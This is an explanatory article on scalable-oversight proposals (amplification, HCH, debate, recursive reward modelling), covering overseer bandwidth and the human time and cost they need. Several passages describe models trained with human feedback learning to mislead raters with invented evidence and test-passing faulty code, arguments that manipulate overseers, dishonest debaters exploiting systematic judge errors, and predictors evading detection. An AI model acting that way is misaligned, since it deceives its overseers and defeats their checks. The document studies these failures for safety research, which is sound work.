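# Supervising AI by splitting up problems: how much human judgement it takes, and whether many short efforts can replace one long one

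## What are task decomposition and amplification?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Several of its best-known proposals use task decomposition, in which someone splits a hard question into subquestions, people or AI models answer them separately, and someone combines their answers into an answer to the original question. Amplification uses decomposition in training. A person who can hand subquestions to many copies of an AI assistant should answer better than either the person or the assistant alone, and the next assistant can then learn from those answers. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), worked out the main ideas between 2016 and 2018.

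### Where human ratings fail

To train a model, developers need a training signal, some way of telling good output from bad. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a simulated car is driving well. But nobody can confidently tell which of two designs for a city's transit system is better by looking them over, and waiting to see how the city fares would provide new data only after ten years.

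Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for training chatbots. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. This rewards outputs for looking good to the raters, which on easy tasks is nearly the same as being good.

On harder tasks, human approval and correctness diverge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how far, by comparing people's verdicts on a model's work before and after training. People had three minutes to check an answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. For one of the question-answering models, approval rose by 6 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For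 programs, the training reward was passing two very simple tests, as a stand-in for human checking, and that share rose by 18.3 points. The trained models had learned to do things like invent evidence for a wrong answer and write faulty code that still passed the checkers' own tests.

The models were small and the judges were hurried. The correct answers about the passages came from people who had no time limit, so humans could answer the reading questions, just not in three minutes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, addresses harder tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. An example is deciding how much a set of honesty tests reveals about how a model will behave once it is in use. More time helps less there, because experts who have thought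 hard about such a question still disagree. Training on their approval also makes matters worse, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

The term "scalable oversight" refers to two problems. Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both definitions and states that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. The work described below therefore consists mostly of proposals and experiments.

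### Splitting a question

"Tell me how to invest $100k to achieve the most social good" is one of the sample tasks in Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*. Ought is a non-profit that studied how to divide up thinking. It asked what would happen if every worker on such a task were available for only 15 minutes and then left for good. No such worker could do the task, though many could do a piece of it. One possible breakdown, two levels deep, looks like this:

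- Which problems could $100,000 noticeably reduce?
  - Which serious diseases have cheap and proven remedies?
  - For which of those remedies is money, rather than staff or political will, what is missing?
- Which organisations would spend the money well?
  - What did each one achieve per dollar last year?
  - Who measured that, and did they have a reason to flatter the result?
  - How much has each already raised for next year?
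- Should the donor give now, or invest the money and give later?
  - What could the money plausibly earn over ten years, and are good uses for it getting scarcer?

The person at the top never reads a charity's accounts, and decides from three short answers that other people put together from the answers below them. Suppose the answers are that malaria nets save lives cheaply, that the best supplier of nets has already met its budget for next year, and that a patient donor could give twice as much in ten years. To turn these into a recommendation, the person has to weigh lives saved soon against more lives saved later, which takes values as well as logic because data alone can't settle it. Christiano and colleagues made the same observation about their transit example, where someone has to decide how to compare different benefits and which risks the city should accept.

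According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short announcement of the work by Christiano and colleagues, people need only two abilities. They must be able to identify clear smaller pieces of a given piece of a task, and to do the very smallest pieces themselves, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. OpenAI's example was defending a computer network, which a person splits into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways those attacks might interact. The last subquestion is easy to leave out, and a breakdown without it would miss any attack that uses a router to get at a server.

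### One round of amplification, and the next

Iterated amplification uses this method of answering questions to train a model. One round goes as follows, where H is the person and X is the current model.

1. H receives a question, Q.
2. H writes a subquestion, and a copy of X answers it. After reading the answer H writes another subquestion, and so on up to some fixed number.
3. H reads all the subanswers and writes an answer, A, to the original question.
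4. Developers collect many such pairs of Q and A, and train X to produce A directly when it receives Q.

Steps 1 to 3 are the amplification, in which H and several copies of X form a slow system that is more capable than X alone. Step 4 is the distillation, which trains one fast model to reproduce the slow system's answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), a survey by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, uses the notation Amp(M) for the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. The simplest version of the scheme repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

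At the start, X answers at random. Its subanswers are useless, so H ignores them and answers whatever an unaided person can. X learns to copy those simple answers. In the next round, H can split a slightly harder question into pieces that X can now handle, and X learns the harder answers too. In the donation example, early rounds might teach X to report what a charity achieved per dollar. Later, X can answer directly which charities would spend the money well, so H needs to ask only the top-level subquestions to answer the whole question.

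Each round adds one level of splitting. If distillation lost nothing, the model after one round would match one person working alone. After two rounds it would match a person whose assistants are each as good as a person, and after three rounds those assistants would have assistants too. With k subquestions per person, the model after n rounds would match a tree of 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ people. Real training is less orderly. The 2018 experiments updated everything continuously instead of in separate rounds, and they used a hand-written algorithm in place of H.

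Christiano and colleagues expected to need the tree only for training. The finished model would answer in one go, possibly by a quite different method from the one people used. This could be much more efficient, since solving a problem piece by piece can take far more work than considering it whole. It also means each round of training needs to bring only a modest improvement. If ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one copy, X can still learn from their combined answers.

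The scheme most closely resembles AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained without any human games. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's proposal, explains the similarity. AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggests moves, a slow search uses those suggestions to look ahead and find better moves, and training then teaches the network to predict the search's result without searching. The search is the amplification step, and the training is the distillation step. The scheme differs from AlphaGo Zero in where its goal comes from. The rules of Go determine who won, but nothing outside H determines whether a donation plan is good. The goal is present only in how H splits questions and combines answers, so the scheme cannot simply remove the person.

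Cotra also listed conditions for the result to be safe as well as capable. Distillation and the combining of many copies must not introduce aims that the overseer (the person, or person with AI help, whose answers the model learns from) does not share. Cotra's example, a personal assistant, begins with a model already close to human ability, while Christiano and colleagues began with a random one. The random start is a harder test of the idea, because everything the model learns to do must then come through the person's splits, combinations and unaided answers.

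### HCH and the factored cognition hypothesis

If the rounds continued forever and distillation were perfect, the result would be what Christiano named HCH in January 2016, short for "humans consulting HCH". The definition is recursive, since HCH's answer to a question is the answer a particular person would give if they could ask HCH any subquestions. This describes a tree of people with no limit on its depth, in which each person can consult further copies of the same tree.

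Nobody could build HCH, but it separates two worries about amplification that are otherwise hard to tell apart. The first is whether the imaginary tree would give wise and competent answers, leaving machine learning aside. The second is whether a trained model would come close to the tree or lose something important. Christiano proposed HCH as the most precise description then available of what a person would conclude after ideal reflection. He said he was unsure whether a trainable version would be as capable as the learning methods behind it.

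Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains amplification with a thought experiment. A person with 15 minutes and a computer could look up facts, do some sums and weigh a few considerations, but could not say what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like unless they already knew the physics. In what Ought called a one-step amplification, the person may also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves during those 15 minutes. The copies are as able and willing as the original and have 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that the person sees every answer immediately. Ought then gave each copy 100 assistants, and each of those another 100, and asked which questions would still be out of reach.

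The puzzle is hard because everyone in the tree has at most fifteen minutes. You can ask an assistant to explain supersymmetry, but the assistant starts out as ignorant as you did, and you have to be able to absorb whatever the assistants find in the time you have left. Ought described the worker as a function that takes in text and returns text, with no memory between calls, which makes organising thinking a problem of algorithm design. In a typical call, the worker answers a small question, such as whether two sentences imply a third, or what is one way the first step of a plan could go wrong.

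Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking can be done through small tasks that make sense almost on their own. The research that tests it has the same name. Cotra stated a very strong version of the hypothesis as a condition for the whole scheme: above some threshold of general ability, a person with similarly able assistants and unlimited time and memory could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. Ought thought it reasonable to expect that the strong version is false, because it would mean that enough people, each learning for no more than 15 minutes, could do anything that takes others years of study. It pursued the idea anyway because it thought that aiming for the strong version might lead to systems that improve a great deal with more work before they reach a limit.

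### Splitting up the judging of answers

Amplification uses decomposition to produce answers. Two other proposals from 2018 use it mainly to judge them.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, May 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system says Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge does not have to survey every fact about both places, because the systems steer towards the point that decides the answer. A debate therefore follows a single branch of the tree of arguments that amplification would have to work through. The method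 relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues left for experiments to test.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018). The method uses each generation of AI systems to help people rate the next. Suppose developers want to train a system to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, and a person uses these reports to rate the novel. Developers train the assistants on human ratings of their narrower tasks. Leike and colleagues saw this as a form of iterated amplification in which the model learns from ratings instead of example answers. The assistants' tasks must together cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the plot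 is borrowed, for example, the system can copy plots without getting a lower rating.

### People's time and divisible problems

All three schemes depend on human judgements, meaning single answers, ratings or decisions by a person. In amplification, people show how to split questions and combine answers; in debate, they pick winners; and in recursive reward modelling, they give ratings at every level. Models trained to predict these judgements can supply many of them, but they have to learn from real ones. People are also very slow compared with the software. The assistant in Ought's thought experiment replies at once, but an actual overseer takes minutes or hours, and any part of the training that needs the reply has to wait.

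The schemes also assume that hard problems can be split into pieces that people can judge, and that those judgements can be combined into an answer to the whole problem. Bowkis and colleagues doubted both assumptions for AI safety research. How relevant a particular experiment is to whether a new model is secretly pursuing its own aims is a smaller question than whether the model is safe, but experts may still disagree about it. Splitting helps as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and they left open how often that is true. Combining the judgements can also introduce errors. Ten papers may each give sound evidence that a model is safe, but if they all share one mistaken assumption, a reader who counts them as independent findings will be far too confident.

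The two demands are in tension. Smaller pieces take less of each person's time, which makes it easier to find enough people, but each person also sees less of the problem, and the scheme depends more on the problem being divisible.

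## What do people have to judge, and how much may they see?

People in these schemes mainly choose subquestions, combine the answers, rate finished outputs and settle disputes. In amplification they also answer the smallest questions directly. A mistake does more damage in some of these jobs than in others.

### What a mistake does in each job

A bad choice of subquestions is hard to repair later, because good answers to the others cannot replace the answer to a missing one. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, took the 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and had it split each one into about nine subtasks. People recruited online answered the subtasks the model was unsure about, roughly a fifth of the total, and the model combined everything into a final answer. On questions about long stories, accuracy was 25 percentage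 points higher than that of unaided people, but most of the gain probably came from the model, since hardly any of those subtasks reached a person. There was no gain on three sets of deception questions, which asked whether someone, such as an AI in a conversation, was behaving suspiciously. When the conversation was about gardening, the model wrote subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI was deceiving anyone. The samples were small, with 122 test questions across eight datasets, but more careful answers from people would not have helped with the deception questions.

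Subquestions that are each sensible can also be harmful together. Christiano gave an example in *Universality and security amplification*, his essay on protecting such systems from manipulation. An overseer asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. This assumes that the description is final. A system that acts on the answer has a reason to stop the user from correcting it, since a correction would interfere with the behaviour judged best. Christiano preferred to ask what the system should do given that the description is only a best guess. He thought overseers would need some theory of which questions cause trouble, in addition to good sense, to avoid such traps.

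An answer can be wrong even if all its parts are correct, because the mistake can lie in how they are combined. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, hid sixteen contradictions in four long documents. In one contract, a clause capped compensation and a distant clause removed the cap for data breaches. One AI model reviewed each document whole. Five copies of the model reviewed separate sections, and the system merged their reviews into one report. In a follow-up run on two of the documents, the single model found 87.5% of the contradictions and the five copies found 15%. The copies could miss a contradiction without misreading anything, because each section was fine by itself and they did not know that other sections existed. An overseer in an amplification tree could ask whether two clauses conflict, but would first have to suspect that they might.

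Wrong answers to the smallest questions can make the answers to larger questions wrong too. Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly with each extra level of splitting, because one correct answer needs several correct answers below it. Suppose every answer depends on three subanswers, and each of the lowest ones is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, answers one level up are right 86% of the time, and those two levels up only 63%. A careful overseer can reduce these errors by asking the same question in two ways and comparing the answers.

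Ratings are different because a model trains on them, so it can learn to repeat a rater's consistent mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. After checking the answers online, the freelancers were more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Research questions suggested by the same model did not improve the freelancers' accuracy overall. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people a model's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong. A rater who defers to the model whenever they don't know the answer will look accurate as long as the model is usually right. But their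 ratings add almost nothing when the model is wrong and they don't know the answer, which is when oversight is most needed.

In a debate, one wrong decision by the judge can make the wrong side win. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, researchers at the AI Security Institute distinguished random errors from systematic ones. Asking more judges removes most of the random error. But if people are reliably wrong about certain questions, a dishonest debater can steer towards those questions, so even a rare weakness may decide a large share of debates. The researchers proposed letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the human answers to a small fixed fraction of questions, so that a claim wins only if it can survive that many errors. One reader objected that the attacker could use the whole allowance on the few answers that bear on the claim. The researchers had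 not settled whether the fraction should be of the questions people normally meet or of the odd ones that trained debaters would bring up.

### Training a model to do the overseer's part

Amplification needs far more example answers than a person could write. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, H′, to imitate the way the person H splits questions and combines answers. Their algorithm runs four processes at the same time:

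1. Draw a question Q. H asks a subquestion Q₁, and the current assistant X gives an answer A₁. After k subquestions, H gives a final answer A. Store the whole transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. Train H′ on these transcripts to predict each subquestion that H asked and each final answer that H gave.
3. Draw many more questions. H′ splits them, X answers the subquestions, and H′ combines the results. Store each question with its final answer.
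4. Train X on those pairs, so that it learns to give the final answer directly.

X learns from H′ rather than directly from H's answers, and H′ can keep working through new questions without using human time. H still has to produce new transcripts after the first batch, because X's replies become more useful during training and H′ has to learn how to use them.

Learning to split a question can be much easier than learning to answer it. One task was to work out where a given item would be after, for example, 32 repetitions of a specified shuffle of 64 items. H splits this by asking where the item is after 16 shuffles, and then where an item starting from that position would be after 16 more. Any even number of shuffles can be halved this way, and an odd number needs one extra step. Across five such tasks, the algorithm consulted H between 6,000 and 24,000 times, whereas ordinary training took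 tens of millions of examples with correct answers.

Because a program played the part of H, the experiments could not show whether people can split up interesting questions. OpenAI said that using an actual person would introduce complications and that it planned to do so later. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, because H′ might have to be a good language model before it could imitate a person at all. H′ would also copy H's bad habits. If H tends to forget how attacks on servers and routers might interact, H′ will probably forget it too in every question it handles, and X will learn from all of those questions.

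### Overseers with a day, and overseers with ten words

The program that played H never saw a whole problem, and Christiano and colleagues suggested that people don't need to either. Someone looking for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document could read small parts of it and delegate questions about still smaller parts. In 2018 the alignment researcher William Saunders pointed out that people had two very different ideas of how small the parts should be.

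A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day with the material. They can read as much as time allows, take requests in ordinary language and look at whatever their assistants send back. The main requirement is that they are trying to help. A low-bandwidth overseer can only read small inputs from a finite set, and this limit applies to the assistants' replies as well as the original question. They can't read anything longer, but they can forward it unread and ask someone else for a short fact about it.

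The smaller inputs are meant to protect overseers against manipulation. Christiano used "attack" to mean a series of messages that makes an overseer stop cooperating, for example a clever argument for sabotaging the project. A group of overseers can cope with occasional lapses, because the other members can outvote whoever has one. But a group doesn't help against an argument that would persuade anybody, since ten copies of the same person will all find it convincing.

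Christiano hoped that short questions would be too simple to contain an attack. He defined the complexity of a question Q as k(Q) = −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the chance that a person inventing questions at random, without malice, would come up with Q. A question that many people might ask has low complexity, while a long argument that one person in a billion billion might stumble on has high complexity. Suppose the simplest attack on one person has complexity kᴬ. If the group can split every question at or above kᴬ into pieces that are all below it, nobody in the group ever reads an attack. An attack on the group must then be more complex than an attack on one of its members, and a group made of such groups should be harder still to attack. Christiano was sure this was the wrong definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one.

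Christiano felt fairly safe in assuming that an overseer could read 10⁸ (a hundred million) random questions without meeting an attack. He felt fairly unsafe assuming the same for 10³⁰, and did not know where in between attacks would begin. These were guesses, informed by what testers could check. He estimated that a person writing a question every 30 seconds in a normal working week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. If they look for dangerous questions, they might find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random writing would. A year of their work would then be equivalent to between 20 million and two billion random questions, a range that includes 10⁸. Even at the higher rate, the same team would need about 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover 10³⁰.

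Saunders took the two numbers to be how many different inputs are permitted, with 10⁸ probably safe and 10³⁰ probably unsafe. He calculated that these limits would allow inputs of about 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 5 to 20 arbitrary letters. At the lower limit, an overseer could read a question no longer than "Which of these two hospitals treated more patients last year?" or see an image of only six pixels.

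If the set of permitted inputs is finite, a lookup table could in principle replace the overseer, though it would take a lot of human time to record what the overseer does with every input. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that such a table could solve a problem, however often the system consults it, should have the same doubt about a low-bandwidth overseer. Christiano saw the table as a possible "core" for reasoning that could produce behaviour of any sophistication if used enough times. If amplification worked well, he thought it equally likely that its core would be one people understood or a messy one learned from human responses.

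### What small inputs leave out

People know how to do many things that they cannot explain, and they cannot use much of this knowledge when they see only a small part of a problem. Wei Dai, who debated the scheme with Christiano at length, gave the example of translation. A good translator reads a whole sentence and sees how to put it into another language, without being able to state the rules. If each overseer sees only a few words, nobody reads the whole sentence, so nobody can use this skill.

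Christiano agreed, but proposed to keep splitting anyway. Translations would get worse, and after enough splitting the overseers might know no French and be able to suggest only a dictionary. He called this an impoverished overseer, one who can respond only to the billion most common questions. It would have to recover the lost skill from dictionaries, collections of text, human experts and similar sources. To find out what a sentence means, for example, the overseers could try every way of cutting it in two, list plausible meanings for each half, and ask which pairs of meanings fit together. Dai replied that machines could already learn to translate from examples, whereas this method would require them to reason about linguistics, which they could not yet learn to do. Christiano accepted that amplification can reach an ability only if machines can also learn the steps on the way to it.

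Dai worried more about helpfulness itself. Understanding what a request means, or guessing what the user would object to, also depends on judgement that people apply to a whole situation and can't fully describe. An overseer who works in ten-word fragments would take requests too literally and often miss that they were ambiguous. Learning these things from outside experts would bring back the original problem, because long exchanges could manipulate the experts and short ones would not carry enough information.

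Christiano answered that misunderstanding a user is different from working against one. If an assistant told to make money hacks into a bank because it doesn't realise the user would object, he counted that as incompetence. He thought a system could probably avoid such mistakes, and could in any case recover from them as long as it never tried to escape correction. This answer works only if the overseers can tell whether a step would hide something from the user or take away the user's control. Dai doubted they could tell even this when they see only fragments.

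Christiano had a more concrete argument about images, where the overseer's six pixels seem far too few. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears. When challenged, the debater says two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims become simpler until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily. If so, amplification could follow the same tree of claims in the other direction, from pixels up to the answer "cat".

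Dai thought this would work only for differences that the judge can describe. People can easily tell apart photographs of two friends who look alike, but can seldom say which features they use. Another player had trouble even with cats and dogs. Pupil shape was almost the only feature that reliably settled an argument, because a pale pixel might be a whisker, white fur or light on dark fur. A few informal games are weak evidence, but they suggest that much of what people recognise at a glance is hard to reduce to small claims.

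Saunders became more nervous about amplification after drawing his distinction. Amplification sounds natural if one imagines an AI learning to reason from sensible people with a few hours to think. But Christiano thought low-bandwidth overseers were more likely to make the scheme secure. With such overseers, people must first work out explicitly how to reason in small steps, and the AI then learns to reason that way.

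### Subquestions on which experts disagree

Some questions stay hard even for people who can read everything. Bowkis and colleagues called a task crisp if anyone competent can check whether it succeeded, and fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success. A fuzzy task can still be easy, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. But splitting a hard fuzzy task, such as assessing whether a model is safe, tends to produce several crisp pieces and a few fuzzy ones. Asking a second expert about the fuzzy pieces may add another opinion without settling the question.

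Whether splitting helps depends on how much easier the pieces are to judge and how they combine. Suppose experts judge a whole question correctly 60% of the time and each of three pieces 75% of the time, with independent errors. If the final answer is right only when all three pieces are judged correctly, it will be right 42% of the time, which is worse than judging the whole question. If the pieces are three separate tests of the same claim and the majority decides, the answer will be right 84% of the time. But if the experts go wrong on the same cases in all three tests, the majority will be right only 75% of the time, no better than one test.

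Shared errors are likely in AI safety research because papers build on the same assumptions, reviewers have similar biases, and copies of an AI model have the same weights and training data. Bowkis and colleagues noted that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem related, and that many can fail together if a new model gains an ability they had all ruled out. A debate breaks a claim into deductive steps, so one false step refutes the argument. But a safety assessment has to combine probabilities, and none of the existing schemes has a good way to estimate how closely the errors are linked. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but people would have to trust whoever chose them.

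The case for splitting is stronger when the pieces are easier than the whole and the rule for combining them is known. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, studied multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist, for example, may be unable to name a patient's disease but still be certain that it is not a heart condition. For each question, the method picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that option whether it is correct. The specialist usually says no, which rules out that option.

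These exclusions are enough to measure an AI system's accuracy, even though nobody knows the right answers. With four options, a wrong answer has a one in three chance of being the option that the specialist excluded. If the system chooses the excluded option 10% of the time, it must be wrong about 30% of the time, so its accuracy is about 70%. In general, with K options, accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the excluded option. It takes more exclusions than full answers to get an equally precise estimate, nearly four times as many at 70% accuracy with four options. The method also needs a fixed list of options with exactly one correct, and specialists who never rule out the correct one.

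## How much human time would be needed, and how long would the system wait?

If people had to answer every question in an amplification tree themselves, one hard question could take several working lifetimes. In Ought's thought experiment, each person has 15 minutes and may delegate 100 subquestions. The first level of assistants adds 25 hours of work to the top person's 15 minutes, the second adds 2,500 hours and the third adds 250,000. At 2,000 working hours a year, the third level alone would take one person 125 years, and a fourth would take 12,500 years.

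In general, if a session lasts s hours, each person delegates k subquestions and there are n levels below the top, the total number of hours is

s(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ) = s(kⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(k − 1).

Nearly all of this time is spent at the lowest level, so the number of subquestions per question matters much more than the session length. Halving the length of every session halves the total, whereas halving the number of subquestions per question cuts the third level to an eighth, or 31,250 hours.

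The total hours of work are the same whether people send out their subquestions together or in batches, but the wait is different. Suppose enough people are always free. If everybody sends out all their subquestions together, each level adds one session, and the wait is (n + 1)s, or an hour for the tree with three added levels. But people often need one answer before they can write the next subquestion. If everybody works in r batches and reads each batch of answers before writing the next, the wait is s(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ), or 10 hours for the same tree with three batches. If everybody asks their 100 subquestions one at a time, only one person is ever working, and the answer takes almost 29 years of work around the clock.

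A short wait also requires many people working at the same time, and the one-hour version needs a million. One volunteer sketched a website for much smaller trees. It was modelled on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and the volunteer estimated that it would need between 600 and 36,000 users to answer one question within three hours. The estimate allowed for users being unable to work on a piece of a problem if they have already seen other pieces that give away its context.

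With distillation, the current model answers the subquestions, so each training example takes one session of a person's time, however large a tree the model stands in for. If a session lasts s hours, R rounds of N examples take R × N × s hours. Four rounds of 10,000 fifteen-minute examples would take 10,000 hours, or five person-years. If distillation lost nothing, the model could then answer any number of questions as well as the tree that needs over 250,000 hours for each one. This is why Ought was willing to consider methods that call on a person an enormous number of times. Such methods would take people far too much time, but could become useful once models take over most of the work.

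Nobody knows how large N has to be. The 2018 experiments used their stand-in for a person between 6,000 and 24,000 times. At 15 minutes each time, a person would need 1,500 to 6,000 hours, but the tasks were simple puzzles with exact answers.

### Longer sessions mean fewer examples

A fixed amount of human time produces fewer examples if each one takes longer. A thousand person-years, or two million hours, would allow 8 million sessions of 15 minutes, 250,000 sessions of a day, or about 12,000 sessions of a month. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who doubted that amplification could work, believed Christiano's plan let each imitated person work for only a day because month-long sessions would produce too few examples to train on.

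Very short sessions also waste time, because people have to understand what they are looking at before they can judge it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) measured this in an early, small-scale experiment. The researchers trained simulated robots and game-playing systems by showing people pairs of video clips and asking which was better. Raters needed a while to grasp the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips their time grew roughly in line with the clip's length. A longer clip taught the system more in total but less per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which grasping the situation no longer took up most of the raters' time.

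Getting started takes longer when the material is harder. Suppose someone needs ten minutes to read the background to a question. A 15-minute session leaves five minutes for thinking, so 32 sessions, or eight hours in total, include 160 minutes of thinking. One person working for the same eight hours would read the background only once and have 470 minutes to think.

Amplification is supposed to make short sessions more productive. With capable assistants, a person might produce in 15 minutes an answer that would take them days alone. Developers could instead train a model on recordings of people thinking alone for days, but they would get far fewer examples for the same money. The advantage of amplification disappears if explaining the problem to the assistants takes most of the session.

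### From a few thousand hours to millions of days

As part of his 2018 objection, Yudkowsky calculated how many human samples it would take to catch a dishonest model. He was considering a proposal to train a million predictors of what people would do, in the hope that at least one would be faithful. Where the predictors disagreed, developers would ask a real person and discard the predictors that did badly.

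He imagined a tree that sends a quadrillion messages, with a billion places where a substituted message could do harm. He estimated that a dishonest predictor would need to take only a millionth of the probability away from honest messages to have a chance of slipping in a harmful one. Each comparison with a real person would therefore provide very little evidence against it. The odds in its favour would fall by a factor of about 2.7 after a million comparisons, and by about 1,000 after seven million. With a million predictors in the collection, some dishonest ones would survive that test by luck, so he doubled the figure to 14 million. He said he might be wrong, but he thought each bad predictor would require that many comparisons, each needing a person to think for a day.

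Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, regardless of the size of the tree. He gave no derivation in his reply and called it a tricky mathematical problem, though less worrying than the scheme's other problems. He had also become pessimistic about using a large collection of predictors at all, and preferred to look for ways to verify models and understand their internal workings.

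They also disagreed about what would be practical. Christiano said that needing a million people would not rule the scheme out, but he thought it would almost certainly fail if it needed even ten times as much computing as a rival AI project that took no such care. Developers can pay for human work once, during training, whereas a system that needs more computing is at a disadvantage every time someone uses it. He had suggested earlier that society could probably cope with safe AI that cost 10% more, or perhaps even twice as much. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* includes a similar concern, training competitiveness, among its four criteria.

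In 2022 Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, asked how much human data alignment would need in the long run. He thought the answer should affect how developers prepare. If they need a lot, they must recruit and train many people, check their work and guard against sabotage. If they need only a little, they can examine each example closely and perhaps involve the public in choosing the examples.

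Hilton leaned towards thinking that little human data would eventually be needed. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and a model that already understands what people mean by "do what we intend" may need very little data to adopt it as a goal. But reinforcement learning has often needed tens or hundreds of millions of samples to learn simple video games from scratch. Developers might also use more human data than necessary because they trust direct supervision of each task more than a model's own account of what is good.

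One reader proposed a target of under a few hundred hours, which would keep alignment inexpensive. Hilton replied that recent feedback training had used thousands of hours. He thought developers would probably be willing to spend upwards of 1% of total training costs on alignment, and that this would buy well over 100 times as much human data as they were then using.

The table converts these figures into working time and money, assuming eight-hour days, 2,000-hour years and a cost of $50 an hour. It also includes the lookup table, with 10⁸ entries at one minute each, that could in principle replace an overseer who reads only tiny inputs. The conversions are illustrations, and nobody has proposed these budgets.

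| What people would do | Amount of work | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback training around 2022, taken as 5,000 hours | 5,000 hours | 2.5 | $250,000 |
| A hundred times as much feedback | 500,000 hours | 250 | $25 million |
| Fill in a lookup table with 10⁸ entries | 100 million minutes | about 830 | $83 million |
| Yudkowsky's first million comparisons | 1 million days | 4,000 | $400 million |
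| Yudkowsky's figure for one bad predictor | 14 million days | 56,000 | $5.6 billion |

The estimates differ widely mainly because they are for different tasks. Hilton was asking how much data it takes to teach a model what people want, while Yudkowsky was asking how much it takes to expose a model that behaves well almost all the time and is trying not to be caught. Christiano similarly wrote that a capable system needs extremely little human data in principle, but that the technical lower limits on how often to consult people come from wanting to withstand deliberate errors.

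The AI industry could afford most of these sums. Bloomberg reported that Scale AI, a company that supplies human-made training data, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Zhu and Kang cite these figures in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* as a sign of how much developers now depend on human work, often by experts. A million days of thinking would cost $400 million, less than half of Scale AI's 2024 revenue. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue forecasts that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, and writes that human experts already supply a large fraction of the hard tasks used in reinforcement learning.

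This spending pays for many kinds of data, including worked examples and problems with checkable answers. It shows that developers can buy human work in these quantities, but it is little evidence that they can find enough people with the right judgement. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to vet even 100 people well enough to trust them as parts of such a system. Research on decomposition has run on a much smaller scale. In its end-of-year update, Ought (2018) reported about 100 participant-hours of experiments. By October 2019, it had more than 60 participants working over 150 hours a week in total.

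### Getting more from each judgement

Any number of models can learn from the same set of labelled photographs, but feedback on a model's own outputs is harder to reuse, as Christiano explained in *Efficient feedback*. If a question-answering model writes its own answers, people have to rate them. A new model will write different answers, and so will the same model as it improves during training, so people have to provide new ratings in both cases. Christiano saw this repeated need for human feedback as an obstacle to research as well as to eventual use, and suggested several ways to reduce it.

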